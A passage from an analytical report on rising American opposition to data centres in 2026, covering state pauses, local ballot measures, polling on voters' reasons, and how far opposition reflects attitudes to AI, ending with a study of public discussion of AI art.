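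The August order could delay about 300 large data centres but left out many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Projects that generate their own power were exempt, TechSpot reports, and the state's Republican agriculture commissioner called the order "all hat and no cattle". The September order probably applied to some of the exempt projects, because large gas generators usually need air permits.

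State legislatures elsewhere have moved in the same direction without going as far. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 11% of the 473 data centre bills in the 2026 sessions would introduce or increase incentives for the industry, compared with 32% of the bills in a review a year earlier. At least 18 legislatures had considered statewide bans by May, but Clark and colleagues note that many of the bills were stuck in committee. In October, Virginia lawmakers proposed moratoria (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026). Washington State's governor backed tighter regulation in December, while campaigners continued to push for a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

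In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill for a nationwide moratorium on data centres. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) called passage of any such measure far-fetched. In the Caltech team's March survey, 35% favoured a national ban, 20% opposed it and 45% were unsure.

### The November 2026 elections

Voters have also restricted data centres directly. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the first American referendum against them by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban, which only another vote can lift (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

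On 3 November, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures affecting data centres, and opponents of data centres won all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and at least five banned them outright. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45 measures, perhaps because it includes more zoning questions.

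These results overstate national opposition a little because the 41 places are not a random sample. Measures usually reach the ballot in towns where opponents have already organised. Some votes, including one in New Jersey and several in Illinois, were only advisory. But the margins were wide, and several Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. The results also fit the exit polls, in which about three-quarters of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

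The effect on races between candidates is much harder to judge. Ruddock's opinion piece *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) lists winners who had campaigned on the issue, including the next governors of Georgia and Maine, who want statewide pauses, and Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas after dismissing the August pause as too little, too late. Ruddock also notes that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that voters were worried about the cost of living in general. Many of these winners were Democrats in a good year for Democrats, so they might have won anyway.

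Data centres had a clearer influence on the five-member commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies. Democrats won two seats in 2025, in elections where data centres' effect on bills became a major point of dispute. A third seat in November 2026 gave them control for the first time since 1996. Ruddock thinks the industry's political spending achieved little. Leading the Future, a political fund, and groups linked to it spent millions of dollars across the country. The fund's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One affiliate spent heavily in Ohio, where all ten towns and villages that worked with the campaign group Conserve Ohio passed their restrictions.

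### What have companies and governments offered in return?

Companies have mostly promised to pay for their own power and to use less water. OpenAI and Microsoft have pledged to cover the energy costs of their data centres, Bove reports, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google have published plans to cut water use. In March 2026, large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades their data centres need. Late in 2025, Meta spent more than $6 million on advertisements about how data centres benefit local economies.

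Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies have kept their promises about power. When a utility builds a line or a power plant for a data centre, state regulators decide how much of the cost the utility may recover from other customers. A company can therefore pay its own bill in full while households still pay for part of the equipment that serves it. The pledge will protect households only if regulators set separate rates for data centres or make the companies pay for the equipment up front, which is why the commission seats in Georgia matter.

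Texas is still trying to make data centres pay in full for the infrastructure that serves them. Governor Abbott told regulators to require this in June 2026. The chair of the state's utility commission replied in July, describing the steps it had already taken and asking the legislature for more power over the industry. In September, after the White House pledge, Abbott was still insisting that data centres "must pay their own way". A state audit asks developers how much electricity and water they plan to use, who owns the projects and what tax breaks they expect. If the state needs an audit to find this out, residents have little chance of checking a company's promises themselves.

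Some concessions are easier to verify because they change the project itself. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary said a planned AI data centre would shrink after lawmakers demanded cuts, according to Fox Business. Voters in one Wisconsin community passed a measure that requires their approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

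## What reasons do opponents of data centres give?

The companies' promises about power and water address only some of the complaints. Opponents also mention traffic, property values, pollution, secrecy and AI itself.

The best evidence comes from open-ended questions. In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its online panel to say in their own words why they favoured or opposed a data centre in their area. Jones reports that half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources. The table combines Jones's summary with fuller breakdowns in The Washington Times (2026), Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* and Gizmodo's *Americans Would Rather Live by a Nuclear Power Plant*.

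| Reason | Share of opponents | What people mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Use of resources | 50% | Water (18%), energy (18%), farmland, wildlife |
| Quality of life | 22% | Property values, traffic, health, population |
| Cost of living | 20% | Higher utility bills and energy costs (15%) |
| Pollution | 16% | Noise, air, water, light, heat |
| Negative views of AI | 14% | General dislike or distrust |
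| Economic impact | 14% | Probably includes the 12% who mentioned jobs or AI replacing workers |
| Specific concerns about AI | 13% | Misuse, ethics, privacy, relying on it too much |

The shares add up to 149%, so many people gave more than one reason. Bonifield (2026), in *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards*, reports a sample of 2,054. If 71% of them were opposed, as in Gallup's March survey, about 1,450 people gave these reasons, and the margin of error is at most 2.6 points. Resources are therefore clearly the most common reason, but the order of the next few could be due to chance. Water and energy seem to be mentioned about equally often, but Gallup counted utility bills separately, so up to a third of opponents may have been thinking of electricity.

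In June, the National Security Institute also asked an open question and counted the words people used. Opponents most often wrote "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters wrote "jobs", "community" and "future". Democrats and Republicans both commonly used "water", but Democrats used "environment" much more than Republicans did. Counting words is a crude method, since a frequent word such as "power" could mean electricity or the influence of technology companies.

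Opponents also have local reasons that national figures don't show. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the opposition as separate fights, in which a town in Virginia and a city in California may have different concerns. Many opponents of the Digital Gateway cared about a Civil War battlefield, a reason most pollsters wouldn't list.

### How many opponents mention AI?

Between 14% and 39% of opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned AI. Gallup found that 14% expressed a general dislike of AI, 13% raised a specific concern about it, and 12% mentioned jobs or AI replacing workers, but the published figures don't show how many people fell into more than one category. Even at 39%, most opponents gave only other reasons. The blogger Andy Masley concluded that at least three-quarters of opponents didn't mention AI, but he left out the jobs category. The other two categories alone could cover 27% of opponents,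 which would leave 73%.

The line between objections to resource use and objections to AI is also blurry. Some people said data centres waste resources, but whether a use of water is wasteful depends on how worthwhile you think its purpose is. Few people would call a hospital's water use wasteful. An opponent who thinks chatbots are worthless might therefore complain about water, and Gallup would count the answer under resources.

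In July, Fox News asked voters for their "primary reason" for opposing data centres. Masley reads the results as mostly worries about the buildings' immediate effects, but points out that the question does not count people for whom AI is a secondary reason. Masley also admits that this reading is convenient for someone who has argued for some time that many of the local fears rest on misunderstood numbers.

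People cite AI much more often when a survey lists it as a possible answer. In May, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults what they would think about if a company proposed a data centre in their community, and let them choose as many answers as they liked. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports that 44% chose job losses from AI or automation and 37% chose AI changing society for the worse, compared with 59% for higher energy or water prices and 50% for environmental damage. The sample included supporters of data centres, so the figures for opponents are probably higher.

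The National Security Institute asked how far each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced people's judgement. Close to 80% of opponents said all five had influenced them. The share of opponents who say AI matters therefore ranges from as little as 14% when they have to think of it themselves to nearly 80% when they are asked about it directly.

### Distrust of companies and officials

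Some of the reasons are about how companies and officials behave. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 77% were concerned about deals made without public input. The same share were concerned about higher electricity bills and about taxpayer subsidies of unknown cost. But respondents rated six concerns separately and could express concern about all of them. Between 73% and 77% were concerned about each, so these figures can't show which concern matters most.

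*What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) describes an online focus group of 100 swing voters that the think tank Third Way held on 2 June. Participants complained about pollution, traffic, noise and energy costs, and many didn't believe that the promised jobs and tax revenue would reach their communities. "We end up paying for their corporate welfare", one said. Most were open to data centres if they thought the benefits would be real.

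Sagatelova and Becker conclude that the opposition has less to do with AI than with distrust of large corporations and government. The distrust is probably real, but the focus group is weak evidence that it matters more than AI. The organisers showed participants the investor Kevin O'Leary and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making the case for data centres, which would itself prompt participants to consider whether they trusted such people. In the O'Leary clip, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked whether 2,000 permanent jobs in Utah justified AI's effect on workers elsewhere. Participants overwhelmingly shared this objection to AI, including liberals who rarely agree with Carlson.

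### Would a data centre make the area a worse place to live?

Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, suspected that people overstated the role of electricity prices in the opposition. In November 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for him, asking whether they would support four kinds of facility in their area and how a large facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. The researchers scored support from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), with 0.5 as neutral. E-commerce warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centres 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

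Two-thirds of people thought a data centre would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds thought it would create long-term jobs.

People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. However, someone who expects higher prices may also expect more pollution and a less pleasant town. Ansolabehere statistically estimated the gap between people who disagreed about prices but agreed about the other effects, and it was about half as large. The 36-point figure was also imprecise, because only 8% of the sample, about 80 people, expected lower prices.

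Expected quality of life mattered most. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices, while the Salata Institute says it was nearly three times as important as anything else in the survey. The two figures can't both be exact, but both put quality of life first by a wide margin.

Bills may still be a major issue. "Quality of life" can include noise, traffic, pollution and perhaps the cost of living, so we would expect such a broad judgement to predict support better than any one of its parts. Some people may also have disliked data centres first and then said that one would make life worse, and the survey can't show which came first.

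The survey also predates the sharp rise in opposition in spring 2026. In November 2025, 40% of the sample supported a local data centre and 32% opposed one. Ansolabehere thinks people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects, but a later experiment in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) suggests that they are also judging the AI industry.

### Are the fears about electricity and water justified?

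The share of people in Heatmap's polls who blame data centres for their power bills rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026, according to TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. Electricity prices did rise by 6.1% in the year to April 2026, nearly double the overall rate of inflation, according to official figures in the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026).

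Data centres are only one possible cause of higher electricity prices. Utilities are also replacing old equipment and repairing damage from storms and wildfires. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* cites a report co-written by Matthew DeCourcey of the consulting firm Charles River Associates. The report found that data centres had not yet raised prices nationally, but linked them to higher power prices in PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, Pennsylvania and much of Ohio.

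Both findings can be true, because a big new customer pushes up the price for everyone when power plants can barely meet demand, but can lower bills when there is spare capacity, by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. A Virginian therefore has better grounds for blaming data centres than someone in a region with few of them. Opponents also worry about future demand. The Washington Examiner cites a BloombergNEF estimate that American data centres' demand for electricity will nearly triple between 2024 and 2035.

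At an event in Oneonta, New York, a resident blamed data centres for a bill that rose from $250.13 in October 2025 to $528.57 in July 2026, NationofChange reports. A single bill is poor evidence either way, and these two months are hard to compare because people run their air conditioning in July. New York is also outside the PJM grid region and has few large data centres.

In some places, people worry about the supply of electricity as well as its price. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* describes residents around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, who didn't know where their power would come from after May 2027 because their supplier had decided to concentrate on data centres.

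Water use is a more local problem. An average American household uses about 300 gallons a day, so the 11.5 million gallons that the Microsoft site in Iowa used in July 2022 would supply about 1,200 homes for a month. That is a small amount for a large city, but it could matter in a small town or a dry region. As an example of poor transparency, Gizmodo reports that a data centre in Fayetteville, Georgia, used 30 million gallons before it began paying for water. That is about a year's supply for 275 homes.

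Clark and colleagues think that misleading early reporting may have exaggerated worries about water, but that the public is right to worry about electricity. They say that Amazon's Project Blue and Google's Project Flo were still cancelled specifically over water use.

A company that generates its own electricity puts less strain on the grid, but gas turbines pollute the air nearby. SpaceX's AI division added turbines at a Mississippi site while facing a lawsuit over alleged breaches of the Clean Air Act, according to Engadget. Air pollution and noise may be the most noticeable effects for the closest neighbours, yet only 16% of the opponents Gallup surveyed mentioned pollution of any kind. This may be because most opponents don't live beside a data centre.

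### Can people say why they object?

The format of a question can change which reason ranks first. When Gallup had opponents write their own answers, water and energy use tied. When Clark and colleagues had people choose their biggest environmental concern in March, 45% picked electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. Losing a job to AI was not an option. In a late-July poll published by Issues & Insights (2026), people chose the most worrying of six possible effects, and 37% picked higher electricity costs while 21% picked greater demand on the grid. Two of the six options were about electricity, which makes their combined 58% less surprising.

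The reasons opponents give also depend on the setting. At a zoning hearing, officials decide how a piece of land may be used. Traffic, noise and water are relevant to that decision, but whether AI is good for the world mostly isn't, so an opponent who cares about both AI and the local effects has good reason to talk about the local effects.

Many opponents are also describing effects they expect but haven't experienced. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found that few people say they know a lot about data centres. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that views of their effects on the environment and energy costs worsened between January and September, while many people remained unsure or were unfamiliar with data centres. Some may dislike the idea of a data centre first and find reasons when a pollster asks. People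 can also be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong. Abel and Johnson's readers, for example, said they would pay more for human writing but did not do so.

*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the local harms people cite aren't their true objection. It points out that data centres are now less popular than coal plants, which do far more damage to health. But people may overestimate the harm from data centres or underestimate the harm from coal, in which case the local harms could be their true objection. Masley makes roughly this argument, and thinks it more respectful to take voters at their word and then argue about the facts.

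Pollsters can test a stated reason by asking people to imagine the problem solved. Sagatelova and Becker cite an earlier Third Way poll about data centres that would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to other customers. Even then, 43% supported building them in their state and 41% were opposed. Some opponents must have had other reasons or not believed that any company would keep such a promise.

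## Is opposition to data centres really opposition to AI?

Opponents of data centres mostly give local reasons, and few mention AI until a pollster suggests it. Commentators disagree about whether these are the opponents' real reasons. The answer matters because cheaper power and sealed cooling loops might win over people who worry about bills and water, but would not satisfy people who want AI to slow down.

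Masley argued in August 2026 that people oppose data centres for the reasons they give, and that commentators tend to find whichever hidden motive suits their own politics. Critics of big technology companies see a revolt against those companies, and people who fear advanced AI see a reaction to its dangers. Masley also fears advanced AI and would find that explanation more satisfying, but thinks the polling points to worries about the data centres themselves.

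Masley argues that anger at technology companies is not the real motive for opposing data centres. If it were, Americans would dislike the companies about as much as they dislike data centres, and would oppose the companies' other buildings too. But most Americans view the largest builders favourably, and warehouses are fairly popular, even though blocking an Amazon warehouse would hurt Amazon more directly than blocking a data centre.

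Masley has withdrawn one piece of evidence, a survey that seemed to show support jumping 31 points when voters learned that a data centre would reuse the same water for ten years. A reader pointed out that the figure meant 31% of people had become more supportive, which could include firm opponents who had softened slightly. This weakens Masley's argument significantly, because the survey was its only evidence that came from changing what people believed about a data centre and measuring the effect.

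The opposing view is that people dislike and distrust AI, technology companies, big money and new building, and complain about water and electricity because those are the easiest objections to raise. Its best evidence is that data centres are less popular than coal plants, which do more physical harm. A Washington Examiner column quotes Heatmap's conclusion that Americans are also more sceptical of data centres than of gas plants, wind farms, battery storage or nuclear plants.

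People who hold this view differ on what opponents really dislike. In NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says the opposition reflects fears that AI will take jobs or even wipe out humanity. The American Prospect (2026), a left-wing magazine, emphasises the wealth and political power of technology billionaires.

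A general dislike of building explains little of the opposition to data centres. In the August poll by Public First and the think tank ITIF, nine of the ten kinds of local development had more supporters than opponents, with net support ranging from +43 for new housing to +2 for power plants and electrical infrastructure. Data centres were the only exception.

### What do Americans think of AI itself?

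Americans view AI unfavourably on balance, though less so than data centres. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a September survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, in which 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably, while 58% viewed data centres unfavourably. Among people under 55, men viewed AI favourably by 58% to 37%, while women viewed it unfavourably by 55% to 36%. Half of Trump's voters viewed AI favourably, compared with 39% of Harris's.

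People can use AI and still worry about it. In Boudreau's figures, 55% of Americans used AI tools at least once a week. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, 18% a positive one, and 35% an equal mix. Of the 13 specific areas covered across the centre's spring and summer surveys, medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm. Expectations were most negative for privacy (net −63), followed by children's safety online (−50) and jobs (−46).

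Dislike of AI is therefore common enough to account for much of the opposition to data centres, but it is harder to show that one causes the other.

### Did opinion of AI fall as opposition rose?

Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%. If growing dislike of AI had caused the backlash, those two shares should have risen too.

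The summer survey had 1,320 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the spring survey was about as precise, the margin of error on the change between them is about five points, so negative expectations of AI may have fallen by as much as eight points or risen by two. Even a two-point rise could not explain the twelve-point rise in opposition to data centres. Annenberg is a university centre with no obvious stake in the result, and the research company SSRS did the fieldwork.

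Masley notes that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed about the same since around the release of ChatGPT. But concern has risen significantly among young adults, who in most polls are the age group most opposed to data centres.

Boudreau reports that AI's net favourability among Americans fell 17 points in nine months, from +8 in December 2025 (49% favourable, 41% unfavourable) to −9. Over the same period, opposition to a local data centre rose 26 points, from 32% to 58%, while AI's unfavourable rating rose 10. Even if everyone who turned against AI also became an opponent of data centres, they would account for well under half the increase in opposition to data centres. Some may also have come to dislike AI because of data centres.

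These results conflict less than they seem to. Navigator asked whether people liked AI, while Annenberg asked how they expected it to affect the country over a decade. Navigator's surveys also cover five months that Annenberg's don't, and much of the decline may have happened in December and January or after mid-July. In both sets of surveys, opinion of data centres changed much more than opinion of AI.

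Neither survey measured how much weight people put on their opinion of AI. Someone could dislike AI just as much in July as in March but think about it more often. Boudreau reports that the share naming AI as a priority for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December to 16% in September, which suggests that some people were thinking about it more often.

### Do people who use AI mind data centres less?

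Annenberg also found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and other traits. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 64% and 60%. Earlier AI use also didn't predict later opposition to one.

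This is weaker evidence than it seems that feelings about AI don't matter. If people who expect AI to harm the country were 30 points more likely than others to oppose a data centre, that would be a large effect. But heavy users are only 25 points less likely than non-users to expect that harm, so we'd expect them to be only about 7 points less opposed to data centres (30% of 25). The measured gap was 4 points. With about 280 non-users and 450 heavy users in the sample, its margin of error is roughly 9 points, so the result is consistent with a true gap of 7.

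Age may also hide some of the effect, because young adults use AI most and were also the most opposed to data centres in Annenberg's survey.

Heavy users of AI lose their optimism about it when asked about privacy or jobs, according to Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the survey. A regular chatbot user might therefore still oppose a data centre because of AI.

### Does it matter what the data centre is for?

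Another approach is to ask about data centres with different uses. ITIF and Public First asked 2,007 adults whether they would support building more of several things in America, including data centres for "online banking, video streaming, photo storage" and data centres for training AI models. The table shows net support for each.

| Group | Banking, video and photos | Training AI models | Difference |
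|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | +18 | −2 | 20 |
| People planning to vote Democrat | +14 | −12 | 26 |
| People planning to vote Republican | +35 | +22 | 13 |
| Youngest adults | +16 | −7 | 23 |

A data centre's purpose affects public support for it, most strongly among Democrats and young people, the groups most opposed to data centres in most other polls. ITIF says that a majority of Americans support data centres for banking or video, but its own figure is 42%, with 24% opposed and the rest taking neither side.

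Opposing AI data centres isn't quite the same as opposing AI, though. Masley cites another poll in which an AI data centre was less popular than a traditional one, and suggests that people may know the AI ones are often far larger. Someone who expects an AI site to use more water could give the same answers as someone who dislikes chatbots.

In ITIF's poll, office space for a new AI laboratory had net support of only +5, although an office uses little water or power. An ordinary office complex had +10 in people's own communities, where support is usually lower. The gap is small, and the two questions differ in other ways, including the mention of a technology company. Still, the comparison suggests that a link to AI somewhat reduces support for a project, even without heavy resource use.

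How close a data centre is seems to affect support about as much as what it is for. Net support was −2 for building more AI data centres in America and −20 for a new data centre in the respondent's community, a further drop of 18 points. However, the community question did not specify the data centre's purpose.

In April, Change Research described data centres to some voters with a mention of AI and to others without one. National opposition differed by only four points between the two groups. If each group included half of the 2,702 voters, the margin of error on that difference is about four points, so the gap could be due to chance.

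The two polls are compatible because Change Research only left AI out of its second version, and by April many voters probably thought of AI anyway. The poll with ITIF gave people a different purpose to think about, one that benefits most of them. The Change Research result therefore shows that mentioning AI adds little to what people already have in mind, but not how they would feel about a data centre they were sure had nothing to do with AI.

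In the release from ITIF, which favours more building, Seb Wride of Public First interprets the poll as a sign of growing concern about AI in general, rather than ordinary local resistance to a large building. This reading is convenient for the industry because it shifts some of the blame away from how developers treat towns. Public First's own slides from the same month also rank resource use as people's top worry. When its respondents chose between hypothetical data centres, water use mattered most, ahead of the number of permanent jobs.

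### How do data centres compare with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills?

The most careful study of what is special about data centres comes from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute. For *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026), the institute randomly assigned 809 American adults to consider one of four facilities within ten miles of their home: a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Each person saw only one, so they weren't ranking the facilities against each other.

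The researchers chose these comparisons because each shares some features with data centres. Warehouses, like data centres, bring to mind a big technology company, usually Amazon, but they provide more permanent jobs. Nuclear plants raise environmental worries but not thoughts of big technology companies. Landfills take up land but are plainly necessary.

People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they liked data centres less than nuclear plants. They also rated how much each facility would benefit themselves, their neighbourhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centres came last for local benefits but nearly level with nuclear plants for national ones. They were the only facility whose expected benefits kept growing as the area widened.

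In their written comments, about a third of participants considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, always positively. Only 15% of those considering a data centre did, and one in five of the people who mentioned them were sceptical. Participants also rated data centre developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of developer, meaning the most willing to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead.

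The National Security Institute concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of a warehouse, landfill or nuclear plant, but that when they evaluate a data centre "they are passing judgment on the AI industry at large". In *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026), the researcher Maura Austin similarly says people are channelling their resistance into data centres.

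The experiment doesn't establish that opposition to data centres is really opposition to AI. Random assignment lets us conclude that the kind of facility caused the differences in people's answers, but a data centre differs from a warehouse in its water use, power use, jobs and novelty as well as its link to AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would have needed to ask some participants about a data centre that wasn't used for AI. Much of what they found also fits an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Residents who expect few jobs and little tax revenue from a data centre have a reason to oppose it whatever they think of AI, and Cole accepts that local costs without local benefits are a large part of the explanation.

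The evidence about distrust is more specific, since warehouse builders, who also remind people of a technology giant, got the best ratings. But Cole suggests that people may see data centre developers as opportunistic because they bring so little to the area. The distrust would then result from the lack of jobs rather than being a separate cause of opposition.

The groups were also small, with about 200 people in each, so a gap of less than ten points between two facilities could be chance. Only about 30 people mentioned jobs when considering a data centre, and about six of those were sceptical. Gallup's larger comparison of data centres with nuclear plants makes that part of the ranking fairly reliable, but the rest is less certain.

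By contrast, Ansolabehere concluded from the Harvard survey of November 2025 that people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects, the Salata Institute reports. Each conclusion could have been right at the time, since opposition rose sharply in the months between the two surveys.

The Virginia institute also has a stake in the subject. It regards data centres as vital to American national security and studies public opinion as a possible constraint on the industry, like a shortage of land or electricity. That view makes the causes of opposition look like an obstacle to overcome, but it gives the institute no obvious reason to attribute the opposition to AI rather than to concerns about water.

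### Are the same people against both?

Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* reports that attitudes to AI and large technology companies were a stronger indicator of opposition than living near a data centre. Milltown Partners, the public affairs firm whose May poll found unusually low opposition, took this to mean that "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness" are the main cause of the backlash.

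Whether people live near a data centre is a poor measure of whether they worry about local harm. People object to a proposed data centre because of what they think it would do, and most of them have never knowingly lived near one. Someone 100 miles from the nearest site could oppose a new one entirely because of water, and Milltown's comparison would count that person as evidence against local causes. Comparing attitudes to AI with beliefs about bills, water and noise would have been more useful.

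Milltown also has a commercial reason to prefer its conclusion. It sells advice on communication, which can do more to address a lack of trust than objections to the size of a substation, and it presents the survey as a guide to the messages most likely to change people's minds.

The University of Texas's June poll, reported in *Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026), gives a clearer view of the overlap. The table compares the share of each group that opposed a data centre in their community with the share that expected AI to be bad for the economy.

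| Group in Texas | Oppose a local data centre | Expect AI to hurt the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 56% | 49% |
| Democrats | 71% | 61% |
| Independents | 62% | 47% |
| Republicans | 44% | 40% |
| Rural | 62% | 55% |
| Suburban | 60% | 54% |
| Urban | 45% | 36% |

The groups fall in nearly the same order on both questions, but group averages can't show that the same people hold both views. The pattern could also have other causes. Democrats might be gloomier about the economy under a Republican president and more worried about the environment, without either view causing the other. Rural Texans had heard more about data centres than people in cities (49% had heard a lot, compared with 36%), which might make them more opposed whatever they thought of AI. Henson notes that the poll had no question about why people opposed data centres, and claims only that scepticism about AI is likely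 to be adding to the opposition.

Young people fit this pattern less well. Among Texans aged 18 to 29, 41% expected AI to help their career prospects, compared with 20% of all Texans, but in most national polls that age group is the most opposed to data centres. Many young people may expect to benefit from AI at work but dislike other things about it.

Public First has evidence about individuals, which is better than evidence about groups. Its slides show that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres than other people. People with this view are also more negative about other local building, which may only reflect a gloomier outlook, but the gap is far wider for data centres. This is the strongest evidence that opinion of AI helps to determine who opposes data centres, though it can't show which opinion came first.

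### How can all of these findings be true?

Attitudes to AI may explain who opposes data centres without explaining why opposition grew so fast. Suppose that 40% of people think AI is bad for the country, and that this share never changes. In spring, 65% of them oppose a local data centre, as do 38% of everyone else, so 49% of the public is opposed. By summer, opposition has risen to 78% and 50% in the two groups, and to 61% overall. The totals match the rise that Annenberg found, but the other figures are invented. People who dislike AI are much more likely to be opposed at both times, but opinion of AI has not changed, so something else made both groups more hostile.

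Beliefs about local harm may explain some of the opposition to data centres. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that significantly more people in Public First's polls believed in July than in January that data centres raise electricity bills, deplete water supplies and are bad for the planet. The share of voters in Heatmap's polls who blame data centres for their power bills nearly doubled between August 2025 and May 2026.

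People who already disliked AI may also have learned that data centres exist to run it. In January, three-quarters of Americans had heard little or nothing about data centres. Making the connection gives people who dislike AI a reason to oppose data centres, but a poll about AI would show no change because they already disliked it.

If people were mainly learning about water and bills, opposition should have grown among both fans and critics of AI, whereas if they were mainly learning what data centres are for, it should have grown most among the critics. In POLITICO's polls, Harris's voters moved much further towards opposition than Trump's, which fits the second explanation because Democrats think worse of AI. But Democrats also mention the environment more often when they explain their opposition, so they might have reacted more strongly to news about water too.

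Most people seem to have both kinds of reason. In the National Security Institute's June survey, 98% of people said more than one factor had influenced their judgement. Opinions about AI may also affect how much local harm people will put up with.

Masley gives AI a smaller role than this, arguing that people's opinions of AI are too mixed to give them a reason to check whether the bad things they have heard about data centres are true. This is close to saying that dislike of AI makes people more willing to believe claims of local harm, which many on the other side would accept.

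### Would opposition disappear if the local harms did?

The two sides differ most on how people would respond to a data centre that causes no local harm. If water and bills are people's real concerns, few should oppose it. If those concerns stand in for something else, most opponents should find another objection.

The most encouraging result for Masley's side comes from Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy. Climate Power (2026) found in February that net support for building data centres was −16 if they run on fossil fuels and +25 if they run on clean energy. This 41-point gap is twice the effect of changing the purpose from AI training to banking in the poll with ITIF. Some of the gap probably reflects how people feel about coal and wind, though, and the group has an incentive to present clean energy as the solution. The fuel a data centre uses is also only partly a local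 matter.

Third Way's poll is less encouraging, since opinion split almost evenly even on data centres that would use no water and pass on no costs. If some respondents had answered the same question without those promises, we could see how much support the promises added.

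## What part has news coverage played?

Much of what people believe about AI training and data centres must come from the news, social media and other people. The public cannot watch a company train a model on a novel, and Fortune (2026) reports that only 23% of Americans in Milltown Partners' May poll thought there might be a data centre near their home.

### What has public discussion of AI art left out?

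Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, tried to find out whether public discussion of AI art reflects what artists think. They ran 17 Google searches, such as "AI art impact on artists", and collected relevant English-language results from the first page of each. This gave them 125 documents from 2013 to 2025, including news articles, podcasts, legal filings and research papers, but no social media posts. They split these into 1,736 passages of about 250 words.

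To represent the artists' views, the researchers turned the answers of 252 working American artists from Lovato and colleagues' 2023 survey into 1,259 short sentences, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers". Software then converted every passage and sentence into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The researchers sorted the passages into 20 topics and looked at which topic each of the artists' sentences fell into.

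About 95% of the artists' sentences fell into two topics, one about whether AI art is authentic and the other about AI as a creative collaborator. Fifteen other topics, covering 58% of the passages, contained none of the artists' sentences. Three of those fifteen were about copyright, legal protection and tools that artists use to defend their work, and together they made up less than 8% of the discussion.

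Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein conclude that public discussion absorbs artists' specific demands into a vague debate about creativity. All 24 positions that artists took on who should own AI-generated pictures fell under the topic of authenticity. Four in five artists wanted developers to disclose their training data, and their sentences fell under the topic of creative collaboration.

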